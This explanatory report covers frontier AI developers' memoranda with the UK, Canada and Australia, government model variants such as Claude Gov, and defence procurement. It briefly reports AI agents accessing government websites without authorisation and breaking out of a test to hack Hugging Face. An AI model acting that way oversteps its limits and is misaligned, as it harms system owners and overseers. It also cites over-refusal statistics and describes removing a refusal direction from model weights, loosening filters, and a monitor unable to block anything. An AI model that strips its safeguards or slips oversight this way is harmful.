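# Frontier AI developers' national security agreements with the UK, Canada and Australia

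## What is a government version of an AI model, and how could an ally get one?

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Cohere in Canada have signed several agreements with the governments of the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Some of the agreements concern public services or safety research. Others involve defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which want help with work that ordinary commercial models often refuse. American agencies have had government variants since 2025, which are versions of a model that a developer trains or configures for government customers, usually so that it refuses fewer of their requests. It is less clear which versions America's allies have.

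Britain's main agencies are the Ministry of Defence, which runs the armed forces, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose National Cyber Security Centre helps protect the country's networks. Canada's Communications Security Establishment and the Australian Signals Directorate each collect foreign intelligence and defend against cyberattack, as GCHQ does.

### Why an ordinary model refuses

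Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, has three layers of protection against dangerous requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which includes declining some requests. Second, filters and monitoring check conversations as they happen and can sometimes intervene. Developers call these first two layers safeguards. The third is a usage policy, a set of rules customers accept when they sign up.

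The filters are often AI models themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a question about hacking, for example, a less capable model answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using its models to design weapons, write targeting software, break into computer systems without the owner's permission, or track people without their consent, including for "battlefield management". Much of this is routine work for a defence ministry or a signals intelligence agency. Refusals can also affect civilian agencies. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the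 agency's work.

How often a model refuses depends heavily on what people ask it. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, who chose questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95% of them, Cohere's Command R+ 81%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 60% and Claude 4.5 Opus 45%. All four models now have successors. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and has an interest in showing that public models refuse often.

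Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals in *ARMOR 2025*, which tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation require. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost no questions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model refused some that contained terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent". The two studies' results are compatible because Johns and colleagues asked about rules and screened the questions by hand to avoid violence, whereas the veterans wanted practical help with military work. Refusals are concentrated in requests for that kind of help, which is also what an agency would want a government variant for.

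### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

The phrase "government model" can cover four different arrangements. They can occur alone or together.

A developer can change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on material chosen for the customer's work. This alters the numerical weights that determine how the model responds, so the change stays with the model on any computer that runs it. The weights can also be edited directly. FitzGerald and colleagues took a military model built on gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, and compared its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gave them a direction associated with refusing, which they subtracted from the weights. The model then answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2% on average. Anyone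 who has a model's weights can attempt this, but customers of Claude or Gemini ordinarily don't have them.

Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights alone and loosen the filters around them. Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest case, since Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Filters are easier to remove than trained behaviour. In the EdgeRunner test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank responses to 13% of the veterans' questions, probably because of a filter. FitzGerald and colleagues presumed that a supplier could remove such filters fairly easily for a military customer, though the model would still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse.

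A usage policy exception lets a chosen customer do something the developer's general rules forbid. It changes only the contract, so the model may still refuse a request that the exception permits. Anthropic wrote its first exceptions in 2024, and its *Expanding access to Claude for government* explains that they allowed selected agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. The models on offer were Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, which commercial customers also had.

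Finally, in a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began this way in April 2026, when the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. The model had no public version. An allied agency in such a group has access to a model that most people cannot get, but the developer may not have altered it for that agency or for security work.

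### Claude Gov

Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025, is the natural baseline for comparison, partly because a lawsuit has put so much about it on the record. Anthropic said it had built the models "exclusively for U.S. national security customers", using those customers' feedback, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, a Nextgov/FCW article, cites an unnamed source who said the models could run in top secret settings.

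Anthropic listed four improvements in the models: they better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data, and they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Read strictly, the last claim covers only classified information. Perhaps ordinary models sometimes refuse to work with a document marked secret because, in civilian hands, it is likely to be a leak. The announcement gives no refusal rates, and Anthropic said the models had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model.

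Nine months later, Anthropic described a broader change. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, refers to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks" and describes Claude Gov as less prone to refuse requests involving military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. Anthropic has reason to stress this because it is suing to show how helpful it has been to the military, but the claim also fits the 2025 announcement.

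The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded further details that neither side disputed. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, three months before the public heard of it. A monitor on Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026 the usage terms for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction.

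Claude Gov combines all four arrangements. Anthropic retrained the model, reduced its filters, relaxed the contract and restricted who could have it. An allied government might get any one of these without the rest, so readers learn little from a report that an ally has "access" to a special model unless they know which arrangements it involves.

Its availability has mostly shrunk since 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give up its two remaining bans, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply chain risk. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, cancelled a deal that had made Anthropic's services available to all three branches of government. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic software moved from 27 August to 2 September,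 and then to a later date (Breaking Defense, 2026). In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

The California court found one supply chain designation unlawful in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld a separate one in September. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude for government*, the surviving restriction covers Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, which leaves other US agencies free to buy Claude. The page still lists the Gov models for classified work on Amazon's cloud.

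There is no sign that Anthropic has opened its Gov models to allies. The product page now describes them as "built for national security missions" and names no country, which is looser than the 2025 wording. But the classified hosting it offers is in the Secret and Top Secret regions that Amazon built for US agencies. The page also presents Rwanda and the Canadian province of Alberta as satisfied users of Claude. Rwanda uses it for work on health and education and Alberta uses it to fix software flaws, but neither mentions a Gov model.

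### How a model could reach an ally

The simplest route is a contract with the developer. Britain has done this for civilian purposes. Anthropic is working with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's public website, building on a memorandum the two sides signed in February 2025. Anthropic's general usage policy would not stop it from offering special terms to an allied intelligence agency. The policy allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to "certain governmental customers", without specifying which country's government. But for Claude Gov, the word "exclusively" seems to rule out such a contract.

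An ally could also get a frontier model through a cloud company or defence contractor. These companies already hold the security approvals that a young AI company lacks, and FedScoop reported in 2025 that developers were working with approved cloud providers to get their technology into government. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through partner platforms. An ally that buys a large data system from Palantir, the American defence software company, or rents computing from Amazon could get a frontier model as one component without signing anything with its developer. There may be little public record of such an arrangement. The developer may also not know how its model is used, just as Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its models.

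The supplier's infrastructure can also limit who gets access. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that Mythos 5.2 had become available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work. The offer is for American public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's vetting, so an allied agency cannot simply order the same service. An Amazon executive said that US citizens operate the infrastructure and that Amazon built it to handle work under ITAR, the US rules on arms exports.

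An ally can also go to a developer outside the United States. Of the four companies, only Cohere, based in Toronto, fits. A Canadian supplier may still rely on American companies. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* mentions that Cohere, like Anthropic, has worked with Palantir on AI for government. An agency with good engineers could instead start from a model whose weights are public and remove the refusals itself, much as EdgeRunner did, if it could accept a model less capable than the best commercial ones.

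The remaining route is through a US agency. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and an American agency could in principle give a partner access to a model it runs. Outsiders might never learn of it. Sharing the model's output would be easier. For example, a GCHQ analyst who reads an American report written with the help of Claude Gov benefits from the model without having access to it.

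### Four questions to ask of each arrangement

1. **Is it binding?** A contract creates obligations that a court can enforce. A memorandum of understanding (MoU), in the cases covered here, is a signed statement of shared intent with no legal force, and either side can let it lapse without delivering anything.

2. **Is the user a defence or intelligence body?** The department behind the GOV.UK assistant is neither. The same goes for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, but for testing, and not so that it could put the model to work.

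3. **Is the model altered or loosened?** Product names are a poor guide. "Claude for Government" sounds like Claude Gov, but it is an application in a secure environment for federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic says it typically receives new Claude models shortly after their commercial release. Words such as "secure" and "sovereign" usually describe where a model runs and who controls the computers. Better evidence would be a developer's statement that it retrained a model, switched off named filters or changed its terms for that customer.

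4. **Does Washington have a say?** It can have one even when no American official is party to the deal. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for all its customers in order to comply, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). By 1 July the Commerce Department had agreed to lift the controls, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. An ally that had bought access directly from Anthropic, with no US agency involved, would still have lost those two models in the meantime.

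## What do the memoranda with the UK, Canada and Australia commit anyone to?

None of the memoranda is legally binding. Since February 2025 Britain has signed memoranda with four developers of frontier models, Canada has signed two with Cohere, and Australia has signed one with Anthropic. No defence ministry or intelligence agency is known to have signed any of them, but two of the British texts mention defence. A few passages about access to models are firmer than the rest.

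### Who signed

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy, signed each memorandum for the UK. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. In June the British and Canadian prime ministers met Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, in Ottawa, and DSIT published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) on the 16th. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed by Kyle and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 21 July.

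Google was the last developer to sign. DSIT published its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* on 11 December 2025, signed by Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory. The party to the memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although the UK government's press release called the laboratory "British-founded". A separate memorandum covers joint research with AISI, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The first research subjects are AI's effect on the economy and ways to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

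Canada signed its first memorandum with Cohere around the time of the same Ottawa meeting. That memorandum covered government services, talent, AI security and research, along with Cohere's plans for Canadian data centres, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, and Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement, signed the second on 19 August 2025. Its text does not appear to be public, so outsiders rely on press reports and the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

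No Canadian memorandum with an American developer has come to light. But according to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined nearly two dozen companies in signing a federal framework that covers data centres' electricity and water use and carries no penalties. Talks can also go ahead without a memorandum, as when Solomon told the Senate of Canada that he had discussed Mythos and Project Glasswing with Anthropic's leadership.

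On 1 April, industry minister Tim Ayres signed Australia's memorandum with Anthropic (Australian Government, 2026) on behalf of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR). *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton) describes it as the first arrangement under the country's National AI Plan. Three weeks later, the government signed a memorandum with Microsoft (Australian Government, 2026) that shares much of the same wording, which makes it useful for comparison.

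OpenAI seems to have no equivalent memorandum with Australia's federal government. Its December 2025 memorandum, part of its OpenAI for Australia programme, is with NEXTDC, a private data-centre company. Emails that DISR (2026) released under freedom of information law show that ministers' offices helped plan the launch, though OpenAI removed the space for a government quote from its press release the evening before. DISR withheld many pages as confidential or commercially valuable, so the emails don't rule out other discussions. South Australia's premier did sign a memorandum with OpenAI (Godde, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*), but an Australian state has no armed forces or foreign intelligence service.

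The table compares the main memoranda.

| Memorandum | Defence or security wording | Access to models | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and Anthropic, February 2025 | Security risks of AI; supply chains | Possible support for startups and universities | No effect on later decisions |
| DSIT and Cohere, June 2025 | A separate heading on defence | Latest models for research fellows | No effect on later decisions |
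| DSIT and OpenAI, July 2025 | Defence and security as possible areas of work | None promised; information about models | No effect on later decisions |
| Government of Canada and Cohere, August 2025 | None in the official summary | Possible deployment in the public service | Clause not public |
| DSIT and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | National cyber resilience | Priority access for AISI and scientists | No advantage or disadvantage; no financial commitment |
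| Australian Government and Anthropic, April 2026 | Shared understanding of national security risks | Possible use in the public service | No preferential treatment |

### How far the defence wording goes

Anthropic's memorandum with Britain's DSIT covers public services, research and supply chains. In it, "security" refers either to the risks that AI systems create, which Anthropic and AISI study together, or to the safety of the supply chain for advanced AI. The memorandum does not mention how the Ministry of Defence or GCHQ might use Claude.

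OpenAI's memorandum goes slightly further, providing that the collaboration "may include" projects across departments to develop "sovereign solutions" to hard national problems, in areas "such as justice, defence and security, and education technology". DSIT and OpenAI did not define "sovereign", which is an awkward word for a solution that depends on an American company's model. They mentioned defence only as an example of a field for possible projects, and did not name a defence body, task or product.

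Cohere's memorandum is the most explicit of the British texts. Under the heading "Defence", DSIT and the company agreed to exchange good practice and "explore opportunities" for the armed forces and related bodies to adopt AI responsibly. Their two examples of what this might involve are "AI training and development" and helping to develop policy positions. The first could mean teaching staff to use AI or training a model for military work. Training a model would come close to creating a government variant, but teaching staff seems more likely, because the other example is policy work and neither concerns the supply of a product. The policy example would let a company that sells AI advise on policy for adopting it.

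Google's memorandum does not mention defence, but DSIT and Google agreed to explore using AI for national cyber resilience, including work to "identify and remediate threats at scale". This is closer to an operational task than anything in the Cohere or OpenAI texts, although the parties did not say which agency would carry it out. Google also committed to supporting the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement between the two governments on science and technology. None of the other British texts ties a developer's work to an agreement with the US.

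A clause in the Australian memorandum provides for technical exchanges with "safety and security institutions" to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and of risks "relevant to safety and national security". The only institution the clause names is Australia's AI Safety Institute. "Safety and security institutions" could be read to include the Australian Signals Directorate, but exchanging information about risks would not give the Directorate a model to use in its work.

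The omission is more telling because, in their memorandum, the Australian Government and Microsoft named the Directorate and promised to continue a joint programme called Cyber Shield. The same minister signed both texts within the same month, so he evidently had no objection to naming an intelligence agency when there was an existing programme to cite. This suggests that Anthropic had no comparable public programme with the Directorate in April 2026, but it is weak evidence about any private one.

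The only reference to national security in the Government of Canada's announcement is Gomez's statement that AI would "fortify" it. The two ministers talked about public services, digital sovereignty and the market for Canadian technology.

### Promises about models

Most of the operative verbs in the memoranda are "explore", "may include" and "intend". The exceptions mostly concern researchers. Cohere "will provide" its latest models to fellows in two British programmes, one that teaches AI skills to researchers from other fields and one that brings overseas AI researchers to Britain. Google promised British scientists priority access to several research tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. It also promised AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. OpenAI's equivalent passage is weaker, covering only a possible programme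 for sharing technical information with AISI.

Only one passage in the British texts describes a version of a model made for a public purpose. In its memorandum with DSIT, Google says it will "seek to develop" a version of Gemini for schools that is grounded in England's national curriculum and meets the government's expectations for safety in education. This version would presumably refuse more requests than the ordinary one. Google also undertook to explore an offer for government departments called "Gemini for Government", but it is unclear from the name alone whether Google would retrain the model, change its filters or just sell it on different terms.

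The Australian memorandum is vaguer on this point. Anthropic and the public service will explore ways of working together, including "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". That could mean changing Claude's training, or it may only describe how Anthropic already trains it. Neither the Australian Government nor Anthropic explained how anyone would check whether the models reflect those values.

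OpenAI made a more concrete offer of customisation outside any memorandum. In June 2025 DISR officials briefed Ayres on OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which the company hoped to work with ten governments. OpenAI would build data-centre capacity, provide a "customised ChatGPT" and help set up funds for startups. Participating countries would have to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States, the officials said. Customisation might mean little more than knowledge of local services and languages, but none of OpenAI's published memoranda with governments promised a customised product.

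None of the British or Australian texts provides for a model that refuses fewer requests, an exception to a developer's usage policy, or installation on a classified network. These features distinguish Claude Gov from the commercial Claude. Where the parties discuss safeguards, they plan to develop or strengthen them. An agency that wanted looser safeguards would need another agreement.

### What the disclaimers leave open

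The first three British memoranda all state that they are "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The last phrase means that a developer can hold a contract with a British agency before, during or after the life of a memorandum, and neither document has to mention the other. Anthropic's memorandum does not mention defence work, but this is poor evidence that Anthropic does none for Britain.

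The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda cover procurement in one loosely worded sentence, which states that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This probably means that it has no effect on them, though read literally, it could mean only that signing will not count against anyone. In December, DSIT and Google agreed on clearer wording, under which taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition. Their memorandum creates no financial commitments and does not require either side to pursue a commercial agreement. They also agreed not to process personal data without a separate agreement. Their memorandum is the only one of the four with an end date, 36 months after the last signature.

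Australia's disclaimer is broader. Anthropic gets no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and the government remains free to deal with Anthropic's competitors. The two parties also noted that they may make "separate arrangements" for particular areas of work. Microsoft's memorandum with Australia says that any such arrangement needs its own approvals and legal review, but Anthropic's does not state this requirement.

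Canada approached procurement differently and did not claim to be neutral between suppliers. Lightbound said he wanted to make the government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions". The August memorandum is non-binding, and in The Logic's *Ottawa will look at Cohere’s tools*, Solomon's spokesperson Sofia Ouslis described "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation" with no money attached. But she also said, in BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*, that considering a home-grown product for public use helps the company export it. The memorandum therefore already had some commercial value for Cohere, even without a contract.

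A memorandum of this kind depends on the continued interest of its signatories, and many of the British ones have left the posts they held when they signed. By September 2026 the minister for AI worked in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Google's memorandum might survive such changes more easily than the others because Kendall signed it on behalf of the Crown, but her successors have no legal duty to act on it.

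### What came of them

The clearest result is the assistant for GOV.UK, which Anthropic describes as one of the first major outcomes of its memorandum with Britain. The assistant is an agent, so it can guide someone through a process in several steps as well as answer questions. It will start with employment, giving job seekers career advice, helping them find training and directing them to the right service. It will remember earlier conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic's engineers are working with staff of the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, so that the government can eventually maintain the system on its own. When the government announced the project, it expected a pilot later in 2026 and said that nobody would have to use the assistant, according to FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*.

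The memorandum did not award this work. The Government Digital Service (2025) published a tender on 18 August 2025 for an agent called GOV.UK Companion, which would help people enter or return to work. The description closely matches the assistant Anthropic is building. The contract's estimated value was £0.

A second service that uses Claude is GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service built itself. It answers questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other government matters using only the guidance on GOV.UK. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it roughly 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team measured its accuracy at 90%, up from 76% in its earliest tests, and the average answer took 10.7 seconds. The latest version uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform for renting AI models.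 The team said it had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. It is unclear whether the memorandum influenced that choice.

Neither service needs a model with fewer refusals. During the pilots, users tried 508 times to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and the team reported that its guardrails stopped every attempt. The Government Digital Service had added those guardrails itself, as one would expect for a service meant for the public.

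By late August 2025, Canada had awarded Cohere no contracts through their memorandum, Ouslis told BetaKit. Civil servants were testing a Cohere model in ParlBrief, which transcribes and summarises parliamentary committee meetings, but that trial began before the August signing. British officials were also using OpenAI's models in a set of office tools called Humphrey before OpenAI signed any agreement with DSIT.

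OpenAI's most serious dealings with Australia in 2026 followed an incident in June, when its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. In a blog post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences, but a blog post has even less formal standing than a memorandum.

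Defence work is harder to trace to the memoranda. Civilian departments signed them, and the results that ministers and companies have advertised are civilian. If the Ministry of Defence bought a model after DSIT had signed a memorandum, it would do so under its own contract and would have no reason to cite the memorandum. Even a defence contract signed soon after a memorandum would not show that one led to the other. Cohere's contracts with Canadian defence bodies, for example, have to be assessed separately from any memorandum.

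### Criticism and replies

Most of the criticism in Britain was of the OpenAI memorandum. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, called it "very thin on detail" and asked for assurances about which public data OpenAI could use for training, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. Computing also noted that the memorandum had no targets or other measures of success. The digital rights group Foxglove called it "hopelessly vague" and warned that government data would be of great commercial value to OpenAI, according to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*.

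DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any later decision, including on procurement, would go through the usual processes. The first point is a direct answer and fits the memorandum, which has no clause on government data. The second amounts to saying that the memorandum contains nothing to worry about yet, which doesn't answer the complaint that it is vague. The memorandum sets DSIT no task, so there is little to hold the department to.

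Critics also objected that the companies had not had to compete. The best evidence for this comes from a different deal, in July 2025, under which Google Cloud offered free training to civil servants. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* that a government source told the Guardian there had been no public tender because no money was changing hands. Kirkwood worried that Kyle's close relations with American companies gave them an advantage in getting such agreements. The BBC found in the government's transparency records that Kyle had dined with Altman in March and April 2025.

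The procurement clauses are the formal response to critics who say the memoranda give companies a commercial advantage. The tender for GOV.UK Companion is a better response, assuming it is the project that Anthropic won. But the tender's price of £0 favours companies that can afford to lend engineers for free. The winner also learns how the department works and gets its model into a public service before any paid contract exists. The critics can therefore be right about the advantage even if every later competition follows the rules.

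The criticism that the UK public sector depends on American suppliers has grown stronger since 2025. That year, campaigners called the Google Cloud deal "dangerously naive" because it could tie the public sector to private technology companies and make them harder to regulate, The Guardian reported. Kirkwood pointed out that ministers were promising sovereignty through contracts and partnerships with the same few American firms. Kyle argued that these companies were "innovating on a scale the British state cannot match". The Government Digital Service can also say that it built GOV.UK Chat so that it could change models, which would help if one supplier failed, but less if the US government restricted several American suppliers at once.

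In July 2026, shortly after the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could take key technologies away, citing recent American restrictions (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). That risk applies to the priority access that Google promised British scientists. The memorandum has no legal force, so it gives them no claim against Google, and even a binding contract would not let Google ignore an American export control.

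Parliament's role has been to ask questions afterwards. In a letter to the minister for AI on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments from frontier developers were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She also said it was a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to be appointed to a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it.

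In November another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The second is the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models. For example, Google could end AISI's priority access to its models without breaking a contract or a law, insofar as that access rests on the December memorandum.

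## What AI have the British and Australian defence ministries bought?

The British and Australian defence ministries have mostly bought secure clouds and data platforms, which can run AI models but also work without them. Neither ministry named a frontier model when it announced its dealings with Google, and Britain named none in its published notices about its Palantir contract. Britain has also started paying for software that would let its forces switch models if a supplier failed or withdrew.

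These purchases have little visible connection to the memoranda. For example, the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud three months before DSIT published its memorandum with Google.

### A classified cloud from Google

The ministry announced the contract on 12 September 2025, shortly before President Trump's state visit, and said it would strengthen secure communications between Britain and the United States. Specialists in defence intelligence and national security will use Google's technology, including its AI, to share classified information with partners, according to the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*. Such users might want a government variant. In its announcement, Google Cloud described a "UK sovereign cloud capability" for the ministry and did not mention the United States.

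The product is Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped. Ordinary cloud customers use the internet to reach computers in the supplier's data centres. With this product, Google supplies both the hardware and the software, and the customer's staff use them inside a closed site with no connection to the internet or to Google's own cloud. A working system needs at least four racks of equipment, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*, and evaluating it costs at least $300,000 a month. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* also lists a rugged, portable version for remote locations.

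Either Google or a partner company can run such a site. Google will probably do this itself in Britain, where it said it would hire a dedicated team to manage the technology. The ministry said its critical data would remain "under direct UK control", but this promise does not cover the software or the people who maintain it.

Allies with whom Britain wants to share information are using the same product or have ordered it. The US has authorised Google Cloud to run it for Secret and Top Secret work, and NATO's communications agency has since agreed to buy it, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*. A common platform should make it easier to exchange data and software, but it does not by itself connect the countries' networks.

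### Does Gemini run on it?

Google's frontier model, Gemini, became generally available on air-gapped sites on 27 August 2025, about two weeks before the ministry announced its contract. Customers could choose Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Early adopters included the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, part of Singapore's defence ministry. Google can therefore supply Gemini to a foreign defence body for air-gapped use, and has said so publicly.

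Neither Google nor the Ministry of Defence appears to have said that Gemini runs on the British system. Google said only that the platform would allow the "responsible integration of Google's advanced AI and machine learning tools". That could mean Gemini, translation software, or tools the ministry would use to build its own models. The platform also runs open models, including Google's Gemma family, so a customer can use generative AI there without Gemini.

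The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, Google Cloud's standard contract terms for the product, restrict generative models on Google's main AI platform to sites that Google operates. This excludes customers that run the hardware themselves or pay another company to do so. The ministry meets the condition if Google's new British team operates its cloud, as the announcements suggest.

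The ministry would not possess Gemini, even with the model on its premises. Under the standard terms, the customer sends requests through an interface and may not download any part of the model. British engineers therefore could not edit Gemini's weights the way EdgeRunner edited those of gpt-oss-20b. When the contract ends, the customer must delete Google's models from its systems.

But the terms allow two changes relevant to whether an ally could have a government variant. Where a service permits it, a customer can modify or disable the safety filters, and is then solely responsible for what the model produces. The terms also let customers fine-tune Google's models on their own data. Only the customer may use the resulting model, and Google needs the customer's authorisation to access it.

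The terms do not make clear whether an air-gapped customer can fine-tune Gemini in particular, or which of its filters the customer can turn off. If both are possible, British staff could make something close to a government variant themselves, without an American agency's involvement or an announcement from Google. But fine-tuning would not necessarily make the model refuse less. A model trained further on intelligence reports might learn their vocabulary and still decline the same requests.

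By default, Google gives governments the same rights as commercial customers and applies its general policy on prohibited uses. The Ministry of Defence is spending £400 million, so it may have negotiated different terms. Google also said it was supporting the ministry's ethical principles under JSP 936, which the ministry describes as its main policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. None of this suggests that Google has altered a model for Britain. If the ministry has Gemini at all, it most likely has the commercial model on a classified network.

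### Palantir's software and the models inside it

Britain's Ministry of Defence has for years used Palantir's software, which brings together information from many sources so that staff can analyse it and plan operations. A £75 million agreement covered work at every security classification for three years from December 2022, according to BidStats' *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). Its £240.6 million successor runs for three years from April 2026, according to the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026).

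John Healey, then defence secretary, signed a partnership with Palantir on 18 September 2025, between the two agreements. Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the two sides would identify defence work worth up to £750 million over five years. According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir and the armed forces would develop AI for intelligence, decision-making and targeting. This would include tools for the "kill chain", in which planners combine information to give commanders faster options for attacking a target. The £750 million was an upper limit on possible work, so the £240.6 million contract is a better guide to what Britain has bought.

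In its notices about the contract, the ministry referred to "data analytics capabilities" and did not name any AI model, so it is unclear whether the software contains a frontier model, as the platforms that supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov did, or a narrower system, such as one that identifies vehicles in satellite images. If it were a commercial Claude model, using it for targeting would require an exception to Anthropic's usage policy.

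The contract itself may be more informative. The ministry said it would supply a redacted copy on request from 90 days after the award, around the end of March 2026. The performance measures it has already published include the platform's availability, the speed of Palantir's support and whether individual military programmes get what they need on time.

The Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir the contract without a competition and gave its reasons in *UK5* (2025), a notice published 13 days before signing. The ministry's analytics run on an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support, so a new supplier would have to rebuild it, obtain security approval again and retrain staff. The change would also disrupt military planning and make it harder to work with allies who use Palantir. These are reasonable grounds for staying with Palantir, but they also show how dependent the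 ministry has become on it, and each further year of use presumably makes leaving more expensive.

### Software for changing models

On 2 December 2026 the British government announced that Arondite, a British defence technology company, will receive £3.1 million for Sovereign Harness, a small project that could limit the armed forces' dependence on any one AI model. The software is meant to let defence users swap models from a wide range of suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

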